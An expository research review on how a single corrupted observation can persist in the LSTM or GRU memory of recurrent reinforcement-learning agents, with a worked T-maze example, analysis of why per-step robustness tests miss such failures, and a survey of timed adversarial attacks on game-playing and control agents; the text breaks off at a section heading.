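# Delayed and lasting effects of single perturbed observations on recurrent reinforcement-learning agents

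## Recurrent agents, their memory, and how one bad observation can matter later

A recurrent reinforcement-learning agent is a program that has learned by trial and error to choose actions and carries a memory from each moment to the next. The memory makes such agents useful when the current observation lacks information they need to choose an action. But a single corrupted camera frame or sensor reading can also enter the memory and change the agent's actions long afterward.

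Researchers have studied this effect by attacking game-playing agents, adding noise to single frames, planting triggers and tampering directly with the memory. Few experiments isolate one bad observation, follow its effect through the memory and also measure the eventual failure. It is therefore still partly unclear how long the effect lasts in the LSTM and the GRU, the two standard kinds of memory network, and why common robustness tests, which examine one step at a time, fail to detect it.

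### An agent that has to remember

At every step, an automated delivery van receives an observation (a camera frame and a speed reading) and produces an action (steering, accelerating or braking). The *policy*, here a neural network, is the rule that turns what the van has observed into an action. An *episode* is one run from start to finish, such as a trip from the depot to a customer. Each action earns a reward, a number that is positive for progress and negative for speeding or hitting something. The *return* is the sum of these rewards over the episode, usually with later ones discounted, as in $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$ with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the network to increase the average return.

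The van passes a temporary sign that sets a limit of 30 km/h beyond the next bend. At the sign, the right action is to carry on as before. Ten seconds later the van has to slow down, but the sign is out of view. The road beyond the bend looks exactly as it does on a day without roadworks, so no rule that uses only the current frame can be right on both days. Problems of this kind are called *partially observable*.

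The formal model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) gives a compact version with states, actions and observations, a probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$ for each next state, a probability $\omega(o \mid s')$ for each observation, a reward, a discount and a distribution over starting states. The agent receives $o$ but never $s$. Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2022) point out in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* that if the agent could see the full state, some policy without memory would always be optimal. This is not guaranteed under partial observability, where the best action may depend on the whole history.

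A *recurrent policy* compresses the history into a vector of fixed length:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(o_t, h_t).$$

The vector $h_t$ is the *hidden state*. The function $f$ updates it with each new observation, and $\pi$ picks the action. (Notation varies. Ni and colleagues use "hidden state" for the part of the environment that the agent cannot see, which is something else entirely.)

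*Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022) measured how much information the hidden state carries about the *belief*, meaning the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the possible true states given the same history. The amount rose throughout training, even on histories produced by random actions. The agent's actions also depend on the hidden state. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), wiping the hidden state in the middle of a trial sharply increased the time the hand needed for its next manipulation. An error in the hidden state can therefore affect the agent's actions much as a false belief would.

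### How an LSTM and a GRU keep and overwrite

Most of the older evidence concerns the long short-term memory network (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU), although newer designs such as state-space models now compete with them. Of the eighteen earlier implementations that Ni and colleagues listed, ten used an LSTM, seven used a GRU and one used both.

An LSTM keeps two vectors, a cell state $c_t$ for storage and an output $u_t$ that the rest of the network reads. The hidden state $h_t$ here means both together. In the standard form, which *A comparison of LSTM and GRU networks for learning symbolic sequences* (2021) sets out (with other letters), the update is

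$$
\begin{aligned}
g^{\text{forget}}_t &= \sigma(W_1 o_t + R_1 u_{t-1} + b_1)\\
g^{\text{in}}_t &= \sigma(W_2 o_t + R_2 u_{t-1} + b_2)\\
g^{\text{out}}_t &= \sigma(W_3 o_t + R_3 u_{t-1} + b_3)\\
\tilde c_t &= \tanh(W_4 o_t + R_4 u_{t-1} + b_4)\\
c_t &= g^{\text{forget}}_t \odot c_{t-1} + g^{\text{in}}_t \odot \tilde c_t\\
u_t &= g^{\text{out}}_t \odot \tanh(c_t).
\end{aligned}
$$

Training sets the matrices $W$ and $R$ and the vectors $b$. The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, so each gate scales every entry of a vector by a factor between 0 and 1. The forget gate sets how much of the old cell content is kept, from none at 0 to all at 1. The input gate sets how much of the new candidate content $\tilde c_t$ enters the cell, and the output gate sets how much of the cell content is passed to the rest of the network.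 For the van to remember "30", the input gate for the entries that store the limit has to open at the sign and then stay nearly shut, while their forget gate stays near 1, until the roadworks end.

A GRU has no separate cell. Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, write it as

$$
\begin{aligned}
z_t &= \sigma(W_z o_t + U_z h_{t-1})\\
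r_t &= \sigma(W_r o_t + U_r h_{t-1})\\
\tilde h_t &= \tanh(W o_t + U(r_t \odot h_{t-1}))\\
h_t &= (1-z_t)\odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde h_t.
\end{aligned}
$$

The update gate $z_t$ sets what fraction of the old content is replaced by new content. The reset gate $r_t$ sets how much the old content influences the candidate $\tilde h_t$. When $r_t$ is near 0, the unit computes the candidate as if the sequence had just begun. Some texts, including *Understanding LSTM* (2019), swap the roles of $z_t$ and $1-z_t$.

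LSTMs and GRUs both add new content to old, whereas a plain recurrent network replaces its whole memory at every step. Chung and colleagues count this as a strength because a feature that the gates protect can survive many steps, but a false feature can survive in the same way. Two differences between the designs could matter when a reading is corrupted. An LSTM can store content behind a closed output gate, so a disturbance may have no effect until the gate opens, whereas a GRU always exposes its full content. A GRU also has to erase the same share of old content as it writes of new, while an LSTM can write without erasing that share. These differences don't settle which network holds an error for longer, because that depends on the gate values learned in training.

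### What the attacker may change

An *observation perturbation* changes what the agent sees but not the true state of the environment. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car with a faulty GPS reading. The car plans its route from the wrong position but moves from its true one, so it may hit a wall. A follow-up, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), gives the example of an Atari game in which the pixels are changed but the ball in the simulator stays where it is. Changing masses, friction or road surfaces is a different problem because it changes the environment itself.

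Without a limit, the attacker could show the agent anything, so most studies cap the size of the change. The agent receives $o_t + \delta_t$, where $\|\delta_t\| \le \varepsilon$. Under the most common measure, no number in the observation can change by more than $\varepsilon$. For their Atari agents, Zhang and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 1/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, so each pixel could change by at most one brightness level.

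A second limit concerns time. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, add a switch $b_t$ that is 1 when the attacker acts and 0 otherwise:

$$\bar o_t = o_t + b_t\,\delta_t, \qquad b_t \in \{0,1\}, \qquad \sum_t b_t \le \Gamma.$$

An episode of $L$ steps has $2^L$ possible on-off schedules, even before any $\delta_t$ is chosen, so attackers use shortcuts to find good moments. *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses the same scheme with a cap far below the episode length. A single bad observation is the case $\Gamma = 1$. The formula also covers accidental noise, where chance rather than an attacker determines the moment and the change.

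### Two routes from one observation to a later failure

Suppose dirt on the lens turns the "30" into an "80" for the one frame in which the van reads the sign. Until the bend, the van still drives as it should, so its position, speed and later camera frames are the same as they would have been with a clean lens. Past the bend, it fails to slow down. The error reached that decision through the hidden state, a path called the *memory route*.

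One bad observation can also have a delayed effect on a van with no memory. Glare hides the lane marking for one frame, and the van steers slightly to the left. The next frame is clean, but it shows the road from a new position, and the van's response moves it again. Some seconds later, a wheel hits the kerb. In this *environment route*, the perturbation immediately changes an action, which changes the world and so changes later actions.

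A small disturbance can take many steps to show its effect through the environment, even when the agent has no memory. In *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Young and Pugeault (2024) trained a memoryless agent to control a simulated walking figure and ran it from starting positions that differed only by 0.0005 degrees in the angle of the torso. The runs looked alike at first but diverged sharply after about 50 steps, with large differences in total reward. Under a passive controller that took no actions, small differences neither grew nor shrank on average, so the divergence came from the interaction between the policy and the body. The experiment is only an analogy for a bad observation, because it disturbed the body rather than the observation, but it shows that a 50-step delay between a cause and its visible effect does not imply that the agent remembered the cause.

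In a real agent, an error can also spread through both memory and the environment. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) treats the two as one joint state, $x_t = (s_t, h_t)$. A perturbed observation at step $t$ at first changes only the memory, $h_t$, and the difference stays there as long as the agent's actions stay the same. Once an action changes, $s_{t+1}$ changes too, and the new state produces new observations, which change the memory further. An experimenter who sees only the final crash cannot tell whether the error reached it through the memory or the environment.

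### Three kinds of test

The *per-step test* checks whether any allowed perturbation of the current observation changes the current action, given a clean memory up to that point. For a recurrent policy the condition at step $t$ is

$$\pi\big(o_t+\delta,\; f(h_{t-1}, o_t+\delta)\big) = \pi\big(o_t,\; f(h_{t-1}, o_t)\big) \quad \text{for all } \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon,$$

where $h_{t-1}$ comes from the clean run. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, state the memoryless version, $\pi(s+\delta)=\pi(s)$, and compute how large $\delta$ can be before the guarantee lapses. Zhang and colleagues report the share of steps in an episode that pass.

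This is a good test for a memoryless policy because, if the action never changes, the next state doesn't either, and the same argument applies at every step to the end of the episode. Zhang and colleagues also prove that, for stochastic policies, the loss in return is at most a constant times the largest shift in the action probabilities. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that constant is almost 20,000 times the largest possible reward. No agent can lose more than 200 times that reward, so the bound is informative only when the probabilities shift by about one percent or less.

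For a recurrent policy, the argument fails at the second step. The action at the sign is the same for "30" and "80", so the van passes the test. But the two readings leave different hidden states behind, and the next per-step test starts again from the clean hidden state. The method is appealing because it takes little computation. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) define the lowest expected return under any allowed sequence of perturbations, which is the quantity one would really want. They note that finding the worst perturbations is NP-hard (no efficient method is known) and that the number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with the length of the episode.

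*Open-loop replay* isolates the memory route. The experimenter records the observations from a clean run, corrupts one of them, feeds the sequence to the agent again and compares the outputs. All later observations match the recording, so any later difference in output must have come through the hidden state. If the network also takes its own previous action as an input, the experimenter has to replay the recorded actions as well, because changed actions would otherwise alter the later inputs. Wang, He and colleagues (2025) used this method on single noisy frames in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*. They found that an unusual past observation can stay in the hidden state and disturb later decisions, which they called *recurrent state contamination*. However, replay cannot show whether the agent would crash, because its actions don't change what it observes. The van's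 policy may call for full speed while the recorded frames show the van slowing down. The agent also cannot notice its own speed and correct it, so replay may overstate or understate the harm.

In a *closed-loop run*, the agent's actions affect what happens next in the environment. The experimenter starts a clean and a perturbed run from the same state with the same random numbers and compares the returns. Only this comparison measures actual failure, and it lets the perturbation act through both routes. To help separate the routes, the experimenter can repeat the perturbed run but restore the clean hidden state immediately after the perturbed step. Any damage that remains started with a changed action at that step, and the rest depended on the memory.

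### What can become of a disturbance in memory

Once a perturbation has altered the hidden state, the difference from the clean run can fade, persist or grow. Suppose each update multiplies this difference by a fixed factor. Over twenty steps, it shrinks to about an eighth with a factor of 0.9, stays the same with a factor of 1, and grows almost sevenfold with a factor of 1.1. Real networks have no single factor, so researchers estimate an average growth rate called the Lyapunov exponent. It is negative when two nearly identical runs converge and positive when they diverge.

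Forgetting quickly can limit how long a bad observation matters, but a van whose memory lost all trace of an observation within a second could not obey a sign it had already passed. The task requires the network to retain some information, and if a perturbation corrupts that information, the network retains the error just as it would have retained the truth. Memory can also help against bad observations, because a long record of good readings can outweigh a bad one. Zhang and colleagues found in their 2021 experiments that LSTM policies could withstand attacks better than memoryless ones. They measured return under an attacker who could act throughout the episode, so their results do not establish how the same policies would cope with one well-placed error.

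The *persistence time* is the number of steps after a perturbation during which the agent's actions, or its *values* (its estimates of future return), still differ from those of the clean run. Counting only until the first step where the actions agree can miss a delayed effect. The van with "80" in memory acts exactly like the clean van for ten seconds before its actions differ, so this method would give a persistence time of zero.

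## A false cue in a T-maze: every step passes and the agent still fails

The T-maze is a standard laboratory version of the van's problem with the roadworks sign. An agent starts at one end of a corridor, where a cue shows which way to turn at the other end. It walks down the corridor, where every position looks the same, and at the junction it has to turn according to the cue, which it can no longer see. The task is simple enough that the effect of a false cue can be traced by hand from the first step to the wrong turn.

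### What LSTM agents learn in the T-maze

In *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* (2001), Bakker gives the agent four moves (north, east, south and west) and an observation of three binary digits. At the start, the digits are 011 or 110, depending on the goal's position. They are 101 throughout the corridor and 010 at the junction. The correct turn gives a reward of 4, the wrong turn gives −0.1, and both end the episode. Standing still also gives −0.1. An agent without memory can only guess at the junction, so at best it is right half the time.

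Bakker varied the corridor length from 5 to 70 steps and trained ten LSTM agents at each length. A run counted as a success if the agent turned correctly in over 80% of episodes while still exploring. In practice, such agents turned correctly in every episode once exploration was off. All ten runs succeeded at each length up to 50, and the number of successes fell gradually at longer lengths. An older kind of recurrent network and a table-based agent with one switchable memory bit both failed at much shorter lengths.

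The decline beyond 50 steps seems to come more from the difficulty of learning the task than from a limit on storage. Bakker (2004), in *The State of Mind*, fixed the agent's behaviour up to the junction and trained only the last choice, and the LSTM then easily learned delays of over 100 steps. Nielsen (2006), in *Solving POMDP with Reinforcement Learning and Extended Long Short-Term Memory*, repeated the original experiment and got one success in 100 runs at length 70. With two learning parameters changed, two of ten runs succeeded at length 144.

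Current LSTM agents also handle a harder version of the maze. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) chains several corridors into an "Endless T-Maze" with a fresh cue at the start of each. In *ALER* (2026), which uses the same maze with random corridor lengths, an LSTM agent had a mean success rate of 1.00 in seven of eight configurations and 0.98 in the other. A memoryless agent scored 0.26 with one short corridor and 0.00 with five.

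Bakker's thesis also examines the internals of one trained agent, on a 50-step corridor where random numbers replaced the first and third digits. Under either cue, "go east" had the highest value all along the corridor, and north or south overtook it only at the junction. Two of the three memory cells held the cue, and their contents still differed between the two cues when the agent reached the junction. Their input gates let the cue in and then mostly closed, while their forget gates stayed at 1 throughout. The third cell filled up with irrelevant observations, but its output gate stayed shut.

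The random digits hardly affected the LSTM's success rate. That result provides little evidence about false cues, because Bakker added the noise only in the corridor, trained the agents with it, and left the cue itself clean.

### One false cue, worked through

The following agent is a constructed example, built by hand so that every number is easy to check. Its observation has a hint $x_t$, a start marker $m_t$ and a junction marker $j_t$. The hint is +1 (turn left) or −1 (turn right) at step 0 and 0 afterwards, as in a T-maze from *Explain My Surprise* (2022). The markers are 1 at the start and at the junction respectively, and 0 elsewhere. The memory is a single cell, empty before the first step:

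$$c_t = c_{t-1} + m_t x_t.$$

The start marker acts as the input gate, so the cell takes in the hint at step 0 and nothing later. At each step the agent takes the action with the highest score:

$$\text{forward: } 10(1-j_t), \qquad \text{left: } c_t, \qquad \text{right: } -c_t.$$

In the corridor, "forward" scores 10, far more than either turn can score when the cell holds +1 or −1. At the junction, "forward" scores 0, and the sign of the cell determines which way the agent turns. The agent goes forward at steps 0 to 69 and turns at step 70, making 71 decisions in total.

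Suppose the true hint is +1. An attacker may change only the hint, by up to 2. The per-step test tries every allowed change at every step, each time with memory from unperturbed earlier steps. The last column of the table shows a run in which the attacker acts once, at step 0, and changes +1 to −1.

| Step | Clean run | Per-step test | Run with a false hint at step 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | forward, cell +1 | forward: pass | forward, cell −1 |
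| 1 to 69 | forward, cell +1 | forward: pass | forward, cell −1 |
| 70 | left | left: pass | right |

The agent passes all 71 tests, one per step. A false hint at step 0 changes the cell but not the action. At steps 1 to 69, the closed gate keeps a false hint out of the cell, and the agent would choose "forward" anyway. The test at step 70 starts from an unperturbed cell holding +1, so the agent turns left.

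In the attacked run, every observation from step 1 onward is correct, but the agent still turns right. With Bakker's rewards and discount of 0.98, a correct turn at step 70 is worth $4 \times 0.98^{70}$, or about 0.97, at the start of the episode. The wrong turn is worth about −0.02. The agent therefore loses all the reward it could have earned because of one false number at step 0. Its position matched the clean run up to the junction, so the error came entirely through its memory and could also be detected with open-loop replay.

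Checking the agent's value estimates in the corridor would probably not reveal the error either. In a symmetrical maze, turning left with +1 in the cell has the same expected reward as turning right with −1, so an accurate value function would give both the same estimate until the episode ended.

The score of 10 is hand-picked, but Bakker's trained agent had the features that matter here. It favored "go east" under either cue, and its memory was largely closed to later observations. The example does assume that the cue has no effect on the actions along the way. In a trained agent, the cue might change those actions slightly, and a per-step test could then catch the false cue early by luck.

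### Why unchanged actions protect only a memoryless policy

For a memoryless policy in any environment, passing the test at every step does guarantee a safe episode. If no allowed perturbation changes the action at any of the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_L$ in a clean run, then a rerun with the same random numbers is safe however many observations the attacker perturbs.

1. Both runs start in $s_0$.
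2. If both runs are in $s_t$ at step $t$, the true observation is the same in both, and the test guarantees that the perturbed agent takes the same action.
3. The same action from the same state, with the same random draw, leads to the same $s_{t+1}$.

By induction, the two runs coincide to the end and earn the same return. The argument requires tests only at the states the clean run visits, so the method takes little compute.

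With a recurrent policy, the induction requires the two runs to agree on the pair $(s_t, h_t)$. Perturbing step 0 leaves the action unchanged, and therefore $s_1$ too, but it changes the hidden state from $h_0$ to $h'_0 = f(h_{-1}, o_0+\delta)$. The test at step 1 only covered what the agent does from $h_0$, so the second step of the induction no longer applies, even if the attacker never acts again. In the T-maze, the difference in hidden state does no harm for 69 steps and then determines which way the agent turns.

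The same gap undoes Zhang and colleagues' bound on the loss in return, which scales with the largest shift in action probabilities. With clean memory that shift is zero for the constructed agent, so the bound would promise no loss at all. The actual loss is about 1.0. The theorem is sound, but its proof assumes a memoryless policy. (Some published certificates instead aim at a lower bound on performance over the whole episode, as in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026).)

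We can repair the induction by counting the agent's writes to memory as actions. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) build such agents in *The Act of Remembering*. Each agent observes the current contents of an external memory along with the world, and chooses one action for each. In their example, an agent must press a button to switch off a downward force before it can easily reach a cookie. If it records too early that the force is off, it acts as though the way were clear. They give this as a reason learning can become unstable, with no attacker involved, but it is the same kind of error as a false cue.

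The policy is memoryless again over the combined observation, so the induction holds if the test compares both the movement and the write. The constructed agent then fails the test at step 0, where the movement is the same but the write has changed from +1 to −1. This stricter test is of little use for an ordinary LSTM, because its "write" is a change to a whole vector of real numbers, and nearly any perturbation alters it slightly.

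A change in memory matters only if it can make a difference later. *What Can a Recurrent State Safely Forget?* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) treats two hidden states as equivalent when they give the same predictions for every relevant future. A disturbance that replaces one state with an equivalent one is harmless, however much it changes the vector. For the constructed agent, cell values of +1 and +0.3 are equivalent because both lead to a left turn, while +1 and −1 are not.

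Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability*, compare how many bits of information about the past the current action requires with how many memory must carry for later actions. Halfway down a T-maze corridor with two equally likely cues, the current action requires zero bits, but memory must carry one. The per-step test examines the current action, so in the corridor it does not check that bit.

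In one of their tasks, a simulated robot sees which side to grasp an object from and which of two slots to put it in, then waits. Its actions during the wait depend on neither cue, but it must remember both, which takes two bits. After the grasp it needs only the bit for the slot, and after the placement it needs neither. With eight policies trained from images without extra help, the robot chose the correct grasp side at least 97% of the time, two steps after seeing the cue. Twenty steps later it chose the correct slot 55% of the time, close to chance. Poor training caused these failures, not a perturbation, but they show how little an agent's early actions may reveal about its memory.

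### How quickly a forget gate clears an error

The constructed cell keeps its content unchanged, whereas a real LSTM cell multiplies its content by the forget gate at every step. If the gate has a constant value $f$ and the disturbance doesn't feed back into the cell in any other way, a disturbance of size $d$ shrinks to $d f^k$ after $k$ steps. Its half-life is $\ln 0.5 / \ln f$ steps.

| Forget gate $f$ | Input to the gate's sigmoid | Half-life in steps | Share left after 70 steps |
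|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.2 | about 7 | 0.0006 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | about 69 | 0.495 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | about 693 | 0.93 |

The second column shows how sensitive the duration is to the trained weights. Adding about 2.3 to the gate's input makes the half-life roughly ten times longer. Nielsen points out that a sigmoid reaches 0 or 1 only at infinity, so the gates always leak a little. Bakker gives the forget gates' value as 1, but a gate at 0.999 would also round to 1 and lose only 5% of the cell's content over a 50-step corridor.

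In a trained network the gates also vary from step to step, so the factor becomes the product of the forget-gate values at every step. A single step with the forget gate near 0 wipes out the disturbance. For a GRU, $1-z_t$ takes the place of the forget gate.

However, a disturbance can shrink and still affect what the agent does. If the constructed cell had a forget gate of 0.9, a false cue would leave −0.0006 in it at the junction, and the agent would still turn right, because its choice depends only on the sign of that value. A true cue would have shrunk at the same rate, to +0.0006.

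Decay affects how much errors that enter later matter. By step $j$ a true cue of size 1 has shrunk to $f^j$, and an opposite disturbance entering the cell then reverses the sign if it is larger. One step before the junction, the disturbance has to exceed 0.93 if $f$ is 0.999, 0.50 if $f$ is 0.99, and only 0.0007 if $f$ is 0.9. A leaky memory is therefore more exposed to errors just before the decision, while in a memory that hardly leaks, a false reading has nearly the same weight whenever it occurs.

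### Holding and fading

The decay formula ignores feedback, which can give a cell two stable values. For example, a cell with the update $c_t = \tanh(2c_{t-1})$ has stable values at about +0.96 and −0.96, and drifts towards the one with the same sign as its current value. If a disturbance lowers the cell from +0.96 to +0.3, it returns to within 0.01 of its old value in four steps. If the disturbance lowers it to −0.1, it moves to −0.96 and stays there until some later input changes it.

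If a disturbance pushes the state of such a cell across zero, the cell keeps it indefinitely. Otherwise, the cell erases it within a few steps. A half-life therefore can't describe how long a disturbance lasts.

LSTM and GRU agents that succeed in long T-mazes tend to have this kind of memory. In *Warming up recurrent neural networks to maximise reachable multistability greatly improves learning*, Lambrechts, De Geeter and colleagues (2021) took hidden states from many different histories, fed the network one constant input for thousands of steps, and counted the distinct end states. Before training, most standard networks had only one, so every history eventually faded. In GRU agents on a T-maze of length 200, the number of end states and the reward rose together during training.

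This correlation could mean that successful learning creates the stable states or that the states make learning possible. Lambrechts and colleagues therefore trained networks to have many stable states before they saw the task. In a T-maze of length 200, these networks reached the optimal policy sooner than ordinary ones, except for an LSTM initialised specially for long delays. Each average came from only three runs. They did not test false cues, but if an agent remembers a true cue by settling into a stable state, the effect of a false cue that puts it in the wrong state should last just as long.

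Stable states can also protect a memory. Zhang and Xu added noise to the hidden state of an eight-state machine at every step. Moving the hidden state to the nearest valid one after each step cut the state error from 0.670 to 0.187. In a memory that stored a continuous quantity, they pulled everything towards zero, much as a leaky forget gate does. This raised the error from 0.108 to 0.574, because the quantity shrank along with the noise.

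They also prove that this difference is unavoidable. To undo every disturbance up to size $\varepsilon$, the memory has to store any two different values more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. A vector of fixed length can store two cues or eight states this way, but not a continuous range of values. A van can therefore in principle protect "30 or 80" completely from small errors, but not an exact distance.

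Later observations may replace even a stable error. In the Endless T-Maze, a false cue causes one wrong turn if the agent overwrites its memory at the next cue. Agents that retain outdated cues keep making wrong turns. Shchendrigin and colleagues found that recurrent agents rewrote their memories more reliably than transformer agents or agents with structured external memory, and they attribute this to learned forget gates.

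Ordinary surroundings may also correct the memory without a special cue. Bakker trained a simple recurrent agent in a maze with varied walls, then moved it elsewhere in the middle of an episode. Its memory no longer matched its position, but after readjusting briefly it took a fairly direct path to the goal. A T-maze corridor can't correct the memory this way, because its observations are the same after either cue. This makes it close to the worst case for a false memory, so persistence in other tasks has to be measured, as Wang and colleagues did with single noisy frames.

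### Lost information and learned fragility

The attack in the constructed example was also a worst case because a hint of +1 changed to −1 is identical to a true hint of −1. Any agent that turns right after a true −1 must also turn right after the false one. No training method or architecture could avoid this error, because the observation no longer contains the original hint.

The limit depends on how far apart the cues are. If an attacker can change each number by up to $\varepsilon$, the agent can confuse two cues once $2\varepsilon$ reaches the distance between them, because the same reading could then come from either. The constructed hints are 2 apart, so the limit is $\varepsilon = 1$, where both can turn into 0. Bakker's cues, 011 and 110, differ by 1 in two of their digits, so at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ both can become (0.5, 1, 0.5). An agent that gets this reading can only guess, which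 earns an average reward of 1.95 at the junction instead of 4. Zhang and colleagues restrict their attacker to states close to the true one, partly to keep the observation meaningful.

Below the limit, the result depends on what the agent has learned. Suppose the agent stores +1 if the hint is above some threshold $\theta$ and −1 otherwise. In clean training episodes the hint is always exactly +1 or −1, so every threshold between the two gives perfect performance, and the reward does not push the threshold towards 0. The agent withstands any perturbation smaller than $1-|\theta|$. With a threshold of 0, that covers everything below the limit of 1. With a threshold of 0.5, lowering the hint from +1 to 0.4 makes the agent store −1 and turn the wrong way 70 steps later.

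Both agents perform perfectly on clean episodes and pass all 71 per-step tests. The second agent fails on a reading that still pointed clearly to the left, so its failure is a *learned fragility*. Training with slightly noisy hints could remove it by penalising badly placed thresholds. No training would help if the hint had become exactly −1.

An experiment that reports a failure after one bad observation should therefore establish whether the agent still had enough information to act correctly. That depends on the whole history as well as the corrupted frame. In another of Bakker's tasks, an agent balances a pole with controls that work normally in some episodes and in reverse in others, and an input indicates which during the first 50 steps. If one of those 50 readings were flipped, the other 49 would still show how the controls work. If the flipped reading made the agent drop the pole,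 the agent would have a fault that better training could fix.

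## Attacks on game-playing and control agents at a few chosen moments

In the T-maze example, the attacker placed a single false observation at the worst possible moment. Researchers who attack trained agents began perturbing fewer observations because an attacker who changes every frame is easier to detect. Between 2017 and 2020, they went from perturbing every frame to perturbing a quarter of them, then a handful, and in some tasks only one.

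These papers measure real failures, such as lost points and crashed cars. They provide much less evidence about memory, because none of them describes a *victim* (the agent under attack) with a recurrent policy, although it is unclear whether one Pong agent had one. Where damage appears some steps after the perturbation, the perturbation's effect through the environment is usually enough to explain it.

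### Timing by preference and by value

The simplest attack on a game-playing agent changes every frame it receives. Lin and colleagues objected that this wastes most of the effort. While the ball in Pong is far from the agent's paddle, a wrong move costs nothing. They proposed to attack only when the agent strongly prefers one action to another, and measured the preference as

$$c(o_t) = \max_a \pi(a \mid o_t) - \min_a \pi(a \mid o_t),$$

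where $\pi(a \mid o_t)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a$. Some of their agents used DQN, an algorithm that learns a value for each action instead of a probability, and for those they first converted the values into probabilities. The attacker acts whenever $c$ reaches a threshold, and tries to make the agent take its least probable action. In their Pong example, a perturbed frame at step 84, with the ball close, turned "up" into "down" and the agent missed. A perturbed frame at step 25 made no difference to the score.

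Across five Atari games, attacking 25% of the steps lowered the score as much as attacking all of them. Each pixel changed by at most 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two brightness levels. But a quarter of an episode includes many observations, not just one, and the final score combines the effects of every perturbed frame.

Lin and colleagues also tried to steer agents into a chosen game state, and succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games when the target was fewer than 40 steps away. The attacker perturbed every frame on the way and made a new plan after each one, so this result measures how long an attacker can keep steering an agent, not how long the effect of one perturbation lasts.

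In *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, Kos and Song (2017) perturbed a Pong frame only when the agent's estimate of future reward was above 1.4, reasoning that the agent was then close to scoring. This attack used about 120 perturbations per episode and was very effective, while perturbing every tenth frame used about 125 and had little effect. The number of perturbed frames was almost the same, so the difference came from their timing.

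In another variant, Kos and Song computed a new perturbation every tenth frame and kept applying it to the frames between. This worked as well as computing a new one for every frame. A perturbation made for one frame evidently still misleads the agent several frames later, but only because it is still in the picture, so the effect does not require the agent to remember anything.

Lin and colleagues gave their agents the last four frames as input, a common substitute for memory called *frame stacking*. A frame corrupted as it enters the stack stays in the input for three more steps, then drops out. Kos and Song describe their input as single images of 42 by 42 pixels. One still image doesn't show which way the ball is moving, so an agent that plays Pong well from such images probably has either a stack or a recurrent memory, but they don't specify which. Even if the agent was recurrent, one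 final score after 120 perturbations could not show which effects its memory carried forward.

### Predicting the consequences

A strong preference at the current step is only a rough guide to what happens afterward. Sun and colleagues instead used a forecast to decide when to attack. Their attacker first trains a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. At each step, the attacker uses the model to predict where the agent is heading and where a wrong action would take it, and attacks only if the difference between their danger scores is large enough. In the racing simulator TORCS, the danger score is the car's distance from the middle of the track.

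Sun and colleagues looked three steps ahead in TORCS because a wrong steering angle usually takes a couple of steps to affect the car. In one run, the attacker predicted that no wrong angle at step 36 would do much harm, and waited until step 64, when it predicted that one would endanger the car by step 67. When they checked such forecasts in the simulator, 81.5% were correct about whether the moment was critical. One perturbed step usually led to a collision or loss of control.

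The preference rule and the forecast led to attacks on different parts of the track. Attacks timed by the preference rule came mostly on a straight, where the agent was collecting the most reward and so had strong preferences between actions. An agent can have such preferences even when the wrong action would do little harm. Attacks timed by the forecast tended to come on the approach to a corner, where the car was unstable.

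This method requires someone to design a danger score for the task. Sun and colleagues therefore built a second attacker, the *antagonist*, which is itself a reinforcement-learning agent. Its reward is the negative of the victim's, and it may attack only a fixed number of times per episode. The table shows how many perturbed steps each method needed to cause a large loss of reward.

| Task | Forecast | Antagonist | Preference rule |
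|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Breakout | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| TORCS | 1 | – | about 80 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | – | 1 | – |
| Inverted Pendulum | – | 2 | – |
| Walker2d (two-legged robot) | – | 3 | – |
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | – | 5 | – |

The antagonist's Atari figures are per life. There are no preference-rule results for the simulated robots because the rule requires a fixed list of actions, and the robots' joints move continuously. For the TORCS comparison, Sun and colleagues trained a separate agent that chose among a few steering angles. *Strategically-Timed State-Observation Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) extends the timing idea to continuous control and criticizes the earlier timing rules for lacking a theoretical basis.

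The TORCS and Hopper results are the clearest evidence in this line of work that one bad observation can ruin an episode. Both come from closed-loop runs with a single perturbed step, which in Hopper lasts about four milliseconds. However, Sun and colleagues designed each perturbation to cause a particular wrong action immediately, so the damage began with that action and could develop through the environment alone. The Atari agents used four stacked frames, and Sun and colleagues do not describe any of their other agents as recurrent.

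### Why these timing rules would miss a false cue

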